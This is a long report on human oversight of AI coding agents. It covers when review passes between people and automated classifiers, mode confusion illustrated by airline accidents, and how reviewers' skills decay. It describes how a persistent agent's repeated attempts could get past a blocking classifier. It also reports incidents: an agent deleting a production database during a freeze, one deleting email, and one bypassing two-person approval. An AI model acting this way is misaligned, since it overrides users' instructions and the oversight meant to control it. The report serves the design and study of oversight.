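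A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The task force recommended more operator oversight and control. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that more operator control also required better-trained crews.

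Giving a person the last word is a weak safeguard if they must decide quickly and without independent evidence, as in the first incident. Most approval requests don't involve that time pressure, but a request that shows only a command and the software's recommendation would also leave the reviewer without independent evidence.

### Who switches in coding agents

Before auto mode became the default, many Claude Code users had already turned off some permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had therefore removed most of the protection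 that the prompts provided.

Other users turned the checks off more directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

People made these switches themselves, but the switches differ in two ways from the kind researchers had in mind. Calhoun's operators could raise the automation when they were busy and lower it later, whereas a saved rule stays in force in quiet periods too, until somebody deletes it. These users also removed the checking instead of handing it to an automated reviewer.

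The product now makes it easy to switch to auto mode when it interrupts the user. A request to run a shell command in Manual mode can include an option that approves the command and moves the whole session to auto mode. The prompt for approving a plan also offers auto mode. To go back, the user has to remember to press Shift+Tab.

Anthropic has chosen the starting mode for most users since August 2026, when auto mode became the default. New users see one notice about the default. Users who had already chosen a different mode keep it, though Anthropic asks many of them once whether they want to change. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

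Administrators can overrule both. They can fix the starting mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode, which also takes running sessions out of it. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A settings file inside a project can start a session in plan mode, but it can't turn on auto mode or bypass permissions, so someone who publishes code can't use the file to switch off the prompts for people who download it.

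None of these decisions depends on how busy the reviewer is, so a badly timed one can make overload worse. If an administrator disabled auto mode for the 40 agents in the earlier example, 1,200 requests an hour would go back to a reviewer who can answer 84.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will restrict these choices for some systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy.

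These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

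Most coding agents probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the high-risk list concerns uses such as hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered. Even then, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it seems to leave room for an automated reviewer. It does require effective oversight, which is harder to achieve. A stop button doesn't meet that requirement well if the overseer can't tell that something is wrong, or is watching too many agents to react.

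### Thresholds for switching out and back

A system that hands over and returns control at the same level of load will switch back and forth whenever the load stays near that level. Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, one for handing review to automation and a lower one for returning it to people. Household thermostats use two thresholds for the same reason. A minimum dwell time, which keeps the system in its new state for a set period after each switch, further reduces the number of switches.

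In this invented example, a reviewer can answer at most 20 requests in ten minutes, and requests arrive at random, averaging 18 in that time. Every ten minutes, the system counts the new requests and decides whether the reviewer or automation will check the next batch. In the two lower rows, the system returns control to the reviewer when it counts 14 or fewer requests, because 14 would keep the reviewer busy 70 percent of the time.

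| Rule | Switches in eight hours | Time under automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over above 20, return at 20 or fewer | about 19 | 27% |
| Hand over above 20, return at 14 or fewer | about 11 | 56% |
| The same, with at least 30 minutes between switches | about 8 | 54% |

The second threshold cuts the number of switches by about 40 percent but doubles the time software spends checking. A team that trusts its reviewers more than its software would have to decide whether fewer switches justify the extra automated checking.

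To decide when to return control to people, the system must count requests as they arrive rather than measure the backlog. The software clears the backlog within seconds of taking over, so a rule based on it would return control almost immediately, even if requests were still arriving too fast for people to review. The system also can't use approval times or planted tests to assess someone who has stopped reviewing, unless it keeps sending that person a few requests.

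Veyrié and colleagues warn that unstable triggers can cause oscillation and undermine trust. Some evidence suggests that a system won't settle down by itself. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tracked the level of automation over time and found no strong evidence that it stabilised within 30 minutes.

In Lagu's other experiment, adaptive allocation reduced errors overall. However, when heart rate triggered the switch and the system transferred only part of the work, people made about 114 percent more errors than under the other combinations. Transferring control gradually may therefore not be safer, and a team that wants to return requests in stages should test that arrangement separately.

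Dwell times should apply only to automatic switches, because a reviewer who sees something alarming has to be able to take control immediately.

### Why people recover slowly

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the return of control in a 1995 experiment on what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on it took longer to decide afterwards, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. Awareness fell most under full automation and less when people had kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was a shift from active to passive processing, so that people had seen the information but hadn't worked out what it meant.

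*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* adds that the person taking over has to understand both the situation and how the automation has handled it so far. That may take longer than handling the situation without automation. After two hours, an agent that takes 300 actions an hour has taken 600. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take five hours, so a reviewer can't catch up by reading every action.

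People don't always perform worse when they take a task back from automation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 non-pilots steered a simulated aircraft, watched its gauges and managed its fuel. For most of them, one of the tasks became automatic after ten minutes and manual again ten minutes later. They performed that task no worse after taking it back than before it was automated. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in performance.

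The two results are compatible because the conditions were very different. In the 1991 experiment, the automatic periods were short, the return was planned, and the gauges showed everything people needed to resume. People were also told to keep watching the automated task, and they noticed about 40 percent of its small irregularities. In a shorter report of the same title, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) point out that long periods of automation remained untested. A reviewer who returns after an afternoon of automated review is in a situation more like that of the people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, and has a longer history to reconstruct.

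Automation that always performs at the same level may leave people less prepared for its failure. The 1992 report describes a second experiment in which software caught most faults on a set of gauges and 24 people had to catch the rest. The share the software caught stayed constant for half the people and alternated every ten minutes between 56 and 88 percent for the others. The second group was much better at catching what the software missed. When the software stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but never did as well as the second. Whether the constant share was high or low made no detectable difference. Planted tests could vary human reviewers' experience without real danger and without making the automated reviewer worse.

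### What the reviewer needs to know

Reviewers recover slowly when control returns to them, so the message they receive then is important. They need to know what caused the switch and that they are now in charge, since people are often wrong about the current setting. They also need to know the agent's task, which irreversible actions it has taken, which actions the software blocked, and how long the pending request can wait. Pausing the agent gives them time to read the message.

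Veyrié and colleagues' assistant always shows who has each task and gives a short reason for each proposal. It also uses forecasts of the next few minutes so controllers can prepare for a change. A review system could likewise help human reviewers prepare when requests are falling and they are likely to take back control.

Claude Code notifies the user when it blocks an action and lists the action on a separate screen, where the user can approve a retry. In most sessions, the agent receives only the name of a rule, such as data exfiltration, as the reason for the block. A reviewer could learn from that name what kind of danger the software flagged, but not why it flagged the action.

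Both Claude Code and Codex also let a person take back control of a single decision. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the user can approve one recently refused action for one retry. The automated reviewer takes that approval into account when it checks the action again, but may still refuse. In Claude Code, the user can approve a blocked action in conversation, but has to name the exact thing that makes it dangerous. For example, permission to overwrite shared history has to specify the branch. This requires the user to think about the action, which clicking "approve" does not.

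### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

When auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the next action goes to the user as an ordinary approval request. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves it. Users can't change these limits.

Three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent keeps trying similar actions and the classifier keeps blocking them. Those blocks can all be false alarms, but false alarms occurring at random at the published rate of 0.4 percent would almost never come three in a row. At that rate, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate, or about 17 hours at 300 actions an hour, so in a very long session the second limit may bring in a person when nothing is wrong.

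Anthropic designed the rule as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Without a limit, such an agent could eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 43 percent after three attempts and 84 percent after ten. Real attempts are probably less independent, since the classifier is likely to block similar commands for the same reason.

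However, Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The same trigger can therefore call for refusal or approval, depending on its cause, and the user has to work out which after a period of not watching.

Anthropic's own study suggests that the fallback to a person is a weak point. Testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier had blocked, or 85 percent, and the fallback sends a person this kind of action. The testers didn't know that the classifier had blocked the commands, and a user who has just seen several blocks may be more careful. Still, the product would be safer if the prompt showed why the classifier blocked the action, and if approving one action didn't immediately restart automated review.

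Codex has a similar rule, but it stops the agent's current turn, meaning the work on the user's latest message, after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Old refusals drop out of the count, so occasional false alarms don't accumulate over a long turn. Stopping the turn also avoids asking a person to approve the contested action on the spot.

Most refusals never reach that point. OpenAI found that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals inside the company. Cursor, which makes another coding tool with an automated reviewer, reports that only about 7 percent of chats using the reviewer interrupt the user at all.

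When an agent runs unattended, there may be no one to take back control. In Claude Code's original design, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can try again, so teams that leave agents running overnight can't count on the limit to stop them.

### A ten-minute return to manual monitoring

Control can also return to people on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to notice when the software failed. All groups noticed few failures during the first 40 minutes.

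One group took over the gauges from the software for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another group, only people whose monitoring fell below a set standard did so. The remaining participants never took over. After the software resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more of its failures than before, so the benefit of manual control lasted beyond the manual period itself.

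As a countermeasure, returning control to people on a schedule worked as well as returning it based on measured performance. This is convenient for review teams, because setting a schedule is much easier than measuring misses.

Ten minutes of reviewing approval requests might help less than the 1996 exercise did. At 84 requests an hour, a reviewer would see 14 in that time, and if one request in a thousand is dangerous, the chance of seeing any dangerous ones is about 1.4 percent. In the 1992 experiment, people had 16 faults to catch every ten minutes once the software stopped working. A manual period of mostly harmless requests might only give the reviewer more practice in approving. Planting dangerous requests would make it more like the 1996 exercise.

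A user can also name a point in the task at which control returns to them. If someone tells Claude Code to wait for their review before deploying, the classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment until they lift the restriction. The agent can't decide for itself that the condition has been met. But in a long session, the software may shorten the conversation and lose the message. A written rule that requires the user's approval before the deployment command runs is more reliable.

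### Returning control when errors cluster

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger based on an agent's recent errors. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. If errors come in clusters, one error is a reason to watch the agent more closely for a while.

They describe this with a Hawkes process, a model originally developed for events that make further events more likely, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a simple version, the expected rate of errors at time t is:

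rate(t) = μ + the sum of α × e^(−β × time since the error), over all past errors

Here μ is the background rate, α is how much each error raises the rate, and β is how quickly that effect fades. The researchers distinguish false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and an error of either kind can raise the rate of both.

The researchers used two sets of records to test whether past errors help predict new ones. The first covered 163 sessions by coding agents in five software projects, and the 78 sessions set aside for testing contained 52 errors. The second covered 950 runs of a benchmark, with 270 failures among 9,017 decisions. In both, models that took account of earlier errors predicted better than matched models that didn't. For the timing of errors in the coding sessions, the gain was useful but modest, equivalent to giving each error about 21 percent more probability.

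These findings are exploratory. The error labels are provisional, and the researchers tried other specifications before settling on the larger test. Clustering also doesn't show that one error causes the next, because a hard task could produce several errors independently. This hardly matters when clustering is used as a trigger, since a hard task is also a good reason to call a person. But it matters a great deal for the claim that a person who steps in will break the chain, which assumes that one error leads to another.

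The rest of the paper assumes that claim and tests its consequences in a simulation. A program learned when to move a project between an autonomous AI and a person who directs the work with AI help. Its score rose with progress and quality and fell with errors, instability, human time and each switch. Scores closer to zero are better, and the units have no meaning outside the simulation.

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
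|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with a memory of when errors occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |

Switching with a memory of errors beat both fixed arrangements. Without that memory, a project that began under human control did worse than if the person had kept control. The amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, people held control for 0.9 percent of the time if errors had half their normal effect on later errors, 46 percent at the normal strength and 74 percent at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human time from 25 percent below the baseline to 25 percent above it cut people's share of the time in control from 76 to 14 percent.

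Yan and colleagues also assume that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens. Real reviewers often learn of an error much later or never, and they may stay alert for only a short time after seeing one. Switches in the model happen at random moments, at a rate the program sets, so the model isn't meant for emergencies that need an immediate stop.

A team could use the data finding without adopting the rest of the model. It could keep a count that rises by one with each blocked action or failed command and decays by half every ten minutes. Three blocks within five minutes would bring the count to about 2.5. Twenty blocks spread evenly over eight hours would keep it near 0.6 on average, so only the cluster would cross a threshold of 2.

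In the simulation, a higher penalty for each switch made switches rarer, much as a minimum dwell time did. It also reduced people's share of the time in control when the AI started in control, and increased it when a person did. If real switches carry a penalty too, the default at the start of a session may determine who does most of the checking.

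## Mode confusion about who is checking

Every handoff or return changes who checks the agent's next action. A reviewer who misses the change may wait for an approval request that never appears.

A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. With Caps Lock on, for example, a letter key types a capital instead of a lowercase letter. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about the current mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes the resulting errors to both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently depending on the mode.

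### How pilots lose track

By the early 1990s, many airliners had a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots lost track of what this system was doing.

One reason was the number of modes. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules. The system also changed modes without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reached a target altitude or when the software acted to keep it within safe limits. Information about the current mode was spread over several displays, and pilots needed a good understanding of the system to combine it. If their understanding was wrong, they expected the wrong behavior and had little reason to look for a change.

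A crash at Bangalore in 1990 shows how a mode can start by accident. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection also started "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores altitude limits. The crew discovered the mode change about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

In a word processor, a mode error is usually a wrong action, such as accidentally typing in capitals. Sarter and Woods noticed that automation adds errors of omission, where the machine changes what it is doing and the person fails to step in. These omissions are the main danger for a reviewer, whose job is to step in.

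### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737 on regular flights and averaged about 1,000 hours in this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. During the hour-long session, the researchers introduced faults and changes of plan, and asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

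Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (automatic control of engine power) pushes the thrust levers forward, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Three of those 16 remembered when asked directly about the autothrottle, so they had the knowledge but hadn't applied it.

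Only five pilots could predict the two main mode indications during takeoff. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode, and another seven suggested at least one method that wouldn't work. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at some point entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it.

The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the display, and some pilots who were looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that a missing indication is a poor warning. The same applies to an approval request that fails to appear.

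These numbers don't show how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations that had already caused trouble. Most pilots managed the routine tasks, but some had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience made a major difference on only three tasks.

### Strasbourg, 1992

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concerns an Airbus A320 that Air Inter was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg at night. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the crew had planned to land on one runway but accepted another to avoid a delay when they were already very close to the start of the new approach. The aircraft began a very steep descent while lining up.

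RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* reports that the descent began at 5,000 feet, at 3,300 feet a minute instead of the normal 800. Two nautical miles later, the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300. At that rate, the crew had about 43 seconds to notice. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, 87 of the 96 people on board died, and the pilots had 162 and 61 hours of experience on the A320.

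Pilots of this aircraft used the same control and small display to set the descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, and a mode setting determined which one the number meant. The usual explanation of the accident is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the display was in vertical speed mode, where "33" means 3,300 feet a minute. The numbers fit this explanation well, since a 3.3-degree descent at 140 knots is about 800 feet a minute.

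The investigators did not establish that this happened, and they found no definitive explanation for the descent rate. According to the Aviation Safety Network, they could not rule out a failure of the control unit, but thought that the design of the vertical mode controls could have contributed. The case is therefore a probable rather than proven example of mode confusion.

The Commission of Investigation recommended showing the chosen value on the main flight display and writing it in unambiguous units. It chose to err on the side of safety, so it did not limit its recommendations to proven causes.

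### Asiana 214, 2013

The evidence for mode confusion is much firmer in the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the aircraft was well above the proper path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected the autopilot's "flight level change speed" mode. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the altitude setting was still 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb.

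The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend faster. According to the NTSB findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The aircraft became too slow and crashed short of the runway.

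Three of the 291 passengers died. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and a late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings, the airline argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to keep a proper speed even after the pilot put it in HOLD.

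The pilot was trying to stop a climb and disabled automatic speed control as a side effect. AIN adds that switching off both flight directors (displays that guide the pilot's steering) at the same time would have reset the autothrottle so that it controlled speed again. Asiana's procedures required this step, so a small deviation from routine left the crew without the protection they expected.

### Six modes in one coding agent

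Claude Code has six permission modes. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, shows what normally happens in each mode if no special rule applies.

| Mode | Edit to a project file | Shell command that could change something |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person decides | The person decides |
| Accept edits | Runs | The person decides, with some exceptions |
| Plan | Has to wait for an approved plan | The classifier or the person decides |
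| Auto | Runs | The classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Runs | Runs |

In the terminal, a status bar always shows the current mode, for example "manual mode on". This is better than the scattered displays that Sarter and Woods studied, but some labels can mislead. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete and move files in the working folder without asking. In "plan mode", Claude Code instructs the agent not to edit. But if the user started the terminal session with bypass mode available, any edit the agent attempts anyway runs without the user's approval.

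Shift+Tab also has two functions in Claude Code's plan mode, much like the control at Strasbourg. It normally leaves the mode, but if Claude Code is showing a finished plan for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts work. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Esc first.

Auto mode can also look like Manual mode. A user who gets an approval request after repeated blocks might conclude that manual review is back permanently, even though approving the request restarts automated review.

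### Which setting applies

Several people can influence the mode and the rules of one session. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the sources of a setting from strongest to weakest:

1. The organisation's managed settings
2. Settings given on the command line for one session
3. The user's private file for one project
4. The file that everyone on the project shares
5. The user's general file for all projects

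When two sources give different values, the value from the higher-priority source applies. If a developer's general file sets the starting mode to Manual and a project's shared file sets it to "accept edits", sessions in that project start in "accept edits", while the developer's other projects still start in Manual. A startup option for the permission mode overrides any starting mode set in these files.

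According to Anthropic's documentation, if a project file sets auto mode as the starting mode, Claude Code ignores that value and uses the built-in default instead of the starting mode in the user's general file. The built-in default is now auto mode for most interactive sessions, so a user who had chosen Manual could apparently end up in auto mode anyway. However, a troubleshooting note in the same documentation describes such sessions starting in Manual, so the safest course is to check the status bar.

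Claude Code combines the permission rules from all levels of settings, so a developer can delete an "allow" rule from one file and still have the same rule in another. Clicking "don't ask again" in a subfolder usually creates a rule for the whole code repository. Claude Code also applies most changes to these files while a session is running, so a new rule can remove an approval request without any change of mode. A status command lists the files Claude Code has loaded but doesn't show which file supplied each value.

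### An approval request that never appears

Auto mode suspends a user's very broad "allow" rules, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic calls its list of suspended rules a best effort, so an unusual rule with the same power could remain active. The suspended rules stay in the settings files, and Anthropic says they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

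Suppose a developer saved a rule that allows every command starting with "python" and then forgot about it. A session opens in auto mode, which suspends the rule. Later, the agent is about to tidy up customer records. The developer wants to approve each step personally, so they press Shift+Tab, and the status bar changes to "manual mode on".

| Agent's next action | In auto mode | After the switch to Manual |
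|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Runs unchecked | The developer decides |
| Upload a file with "curl" | The classifier decides | The developer decides |
| Run "python cleanup.py" | The classifier decides | Runs unchecked |

The agent runs the Python script without requesting approval. The developer switched modes to get more control, but removed the only check on the command that could do the most damage. Approval requests for edits and uploads still arrive, so the switch appears to have worked.

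This is mode confusion in the strict sense, because the software works as documented and the developer is mistaken about what it does. Nearly half of active terminal users had a rule this broad, so many people could run into the problem, though Anthropic's figures don't show how many have forgotten their rule. A developer can prevent it by deleting the broad rule, or by staying in auto mode and adding a rule that requires a person's approval for Python commands.

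Developers who build their own approval screens on top of Claude Code can be similarly surprised. Anthropic warns that in auto, plan and bypass modes, some calls can be approved before the developer's own approval code runs.

### Restrictions that were only instructions

In several reported incidents, a user believed that a restriction was in force and the agent acted anyway. These incidents can look like mode confusion, but the agent may instead have lost or disregarded the instruction. A clearer mode display helps only if the cause is mode confusion.

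In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's report that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent probably disregarded the instruction, since it could describe the freeze afterwards, which suggests that the instruction was still available to it. That evidence is imperfect, because an agent may reread the conversation after the damage and produce a plausible confession. No technical limit stopped the deletion. If the founder thought that declaring a freeze had locked the database, he was mistaken about what the system would enforce, but the incident doesn't show what he believed.

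In February 2026, an AI safety researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. By her account, the software lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation, which it had to do because her inbox was so large. If so, she expected confirmation requests that would no longer appear, much like the developer in the Python example. But no setting had changed, so a mode display would have shown nothing unusual.

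A third incident is closer to mode confusion. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval that production changes normally required, and a cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Whether the safeguard applied depended on the agent's access rather than its memory or obedience. It is unclear whether anyone involved had expected the approval step to work.

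Anthropic says that in its own product, instructions influence what the agent tries to do, while the program itself enforces permission rules. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete*, similarly calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. If a database must stay untouched, withdrawing the agent's access to it is therefore a much stronger safeguard than asking the agent to leave it alone.

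Incident records can't show how common each kind of failure is. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents involving AI agents and found that reports rarely documented approval requirements consistently enough to classify them in detail. Unless investigators know which approvals were switched on, they often can't tell mode confusion from a disobedient agent.

### Remedies

None of the experiments with reviewers described here asked people which mode was active, so we don't know how often reviewers get this wrong or which remedy would help them most. The proposed remedies come mainly from aviation, where much of the evidence for them is also indirect.

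Sarter and Woods suggest reducing the number and complexity of modes, though they acknowledge that customers' varied demands push designers to do the opposite. In Claude Code, administrators can disable the bypass mode. That removes the most dangerous mode and should also make the "plan mode" label more reliable, since plan mode blocks edits with an exception that applies only when the bypass mode is available.

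The system can also announce changes. Sarter and Woods recommend using sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. Their simulator study supports using a signal that appears rather than one that disappears, since pilots were slow to notice an indicator that had vanished. For the developer in the Python example, the most useful announcement would be a message, at the moment of the switch, that Python commands no longer need approval. If the system announced every small change, people would probably learn to ignore the messages, as they do approval requests.

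A constant display of the mode helps only if people look at it and understand it. Three people in the Asiana cockpit missed the change to HOLD. The Strasbourg recommendations included showing not only the mode but also the chosen value, in clear units, where pilots would see it. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be to label each of the agent's actions as checked by a person, by the classifier or by nobody. These labels would have exposed the Python rule the first time it took effect, though possibly after the damage was done. Sarter and Woods also proposed displays that show what the automation has done and what it will do next. A preview of the agent's next few commands, showing who or what will check each one, could warn the reviewer before the damage is done.

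Designers can also look for confusing combinations before anyone uses the product. In formal checking, they list every state of the machine and every event that moves it between states. They do the same for the user's simpler picture of the machine, and a program then searches for states where the two disagree. Human factors researchers have used this to find potential mode problems in a car's cruise control.

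A small version for Claude Code would combine the six modes with two questions: whether a broad "allow" rule exists, and whether bypass mode is available. That gives 24 combinations, or 22 after removing the two in which the session is in bypass mode but that mode is unavailable. The status bar has only six labels for them. If the user believes "manual mode means I approve every command", the search would flag the states with a broad rule. The method finds places where confusion is possible, but it can't measure how many people will be confused.

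An experiment could answer that question cheaply by adapting Sarter and Woods's method. Researchers would pause a session at random moments, show the reviewer the agent's next command and ask who will check it. They could then compare the answers with what the software does, and repeat the test with different displays.

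## Skill decay among reviewers

A reviewer may know who is checking the agent's next action and still be unable to check it well. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then goes for long periods with little practice and takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. They also develop that knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked.

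Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to people who review AI agents. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying when the automation fails, but a company can often pause its agents when its automated reviewer breaks down. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A reviewer's skill therefore matters less for sudden emergencies than for deciding escalated cases and noticing that the automated reviewer has begun to make mistakes.

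### Lost, never learned or not used

Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of use. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this "deskilling" and describes restoring practice as a remedy that is straightforward in principle. A reviewer who never learned the skill needs teaching instead, and one who has the skill but isn't paying attention may benefit more from a shorter shift or a better screen. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish reviewers who have lost competence from those who defer to the software and those who haven't followed the situation.

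A reviewer who has lost the skill, one who never had it, and one who isn't paying attention may all approve the same dangerous command, so approval records alone don't show which problem a reviewer has. A team could learn more by testing reviewers on similar cases with plenty of time and no software to rely on. A reviewer who does well under those conditions probably has an attention problem. If a reviewer does badly, the team needs an earlier score to tell whether they ever had the skill.

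### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would then score below about 92 percent of people who have just finished training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that require accuracy than on those that require speed.

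*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months and half the speed after about 13. If people lost the same share of their remaining accuracy gain each month, they would lose about 10 percent of the original gain in one month and 27 percent in three.

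These estimates are only a rough guide for reviewers. The larger analysis covers skills with a physical component, and Arthur's results suggest that a mental skill such as reading commands could fade faster. But people in both analyses had largely stopped using the skills, while a reviewer who still receives escalated actions keeps some practice. An experienced reviewer's skills probably decline little during a few weeks of automated review, but could decline considerably over half a year.

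### Airline pilots

Pilots have kept some skills better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. Their hand-flying was still good. Without either aid, they left the assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions during the arrival and missed the assigned speed on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

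The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten the procedure. The serious errors came from failing to check where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

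The researchers also switched off the warning system and introduced faults. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, possibly because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30 percent of the differences between pilots. The researchers suspect that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. That is plausible, but they tested each pilot only once, so the result can't show that anyone's skills had declined or that wandering thoughts caused a decline.

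A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which the later paper describes, provides better evidence of actual loss. They trained pilots to a set standard and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Reviewing an agent's actions is almost entirely mental work, so the reassuring findings about hand-flying barely apply to it.

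### Endoscopists

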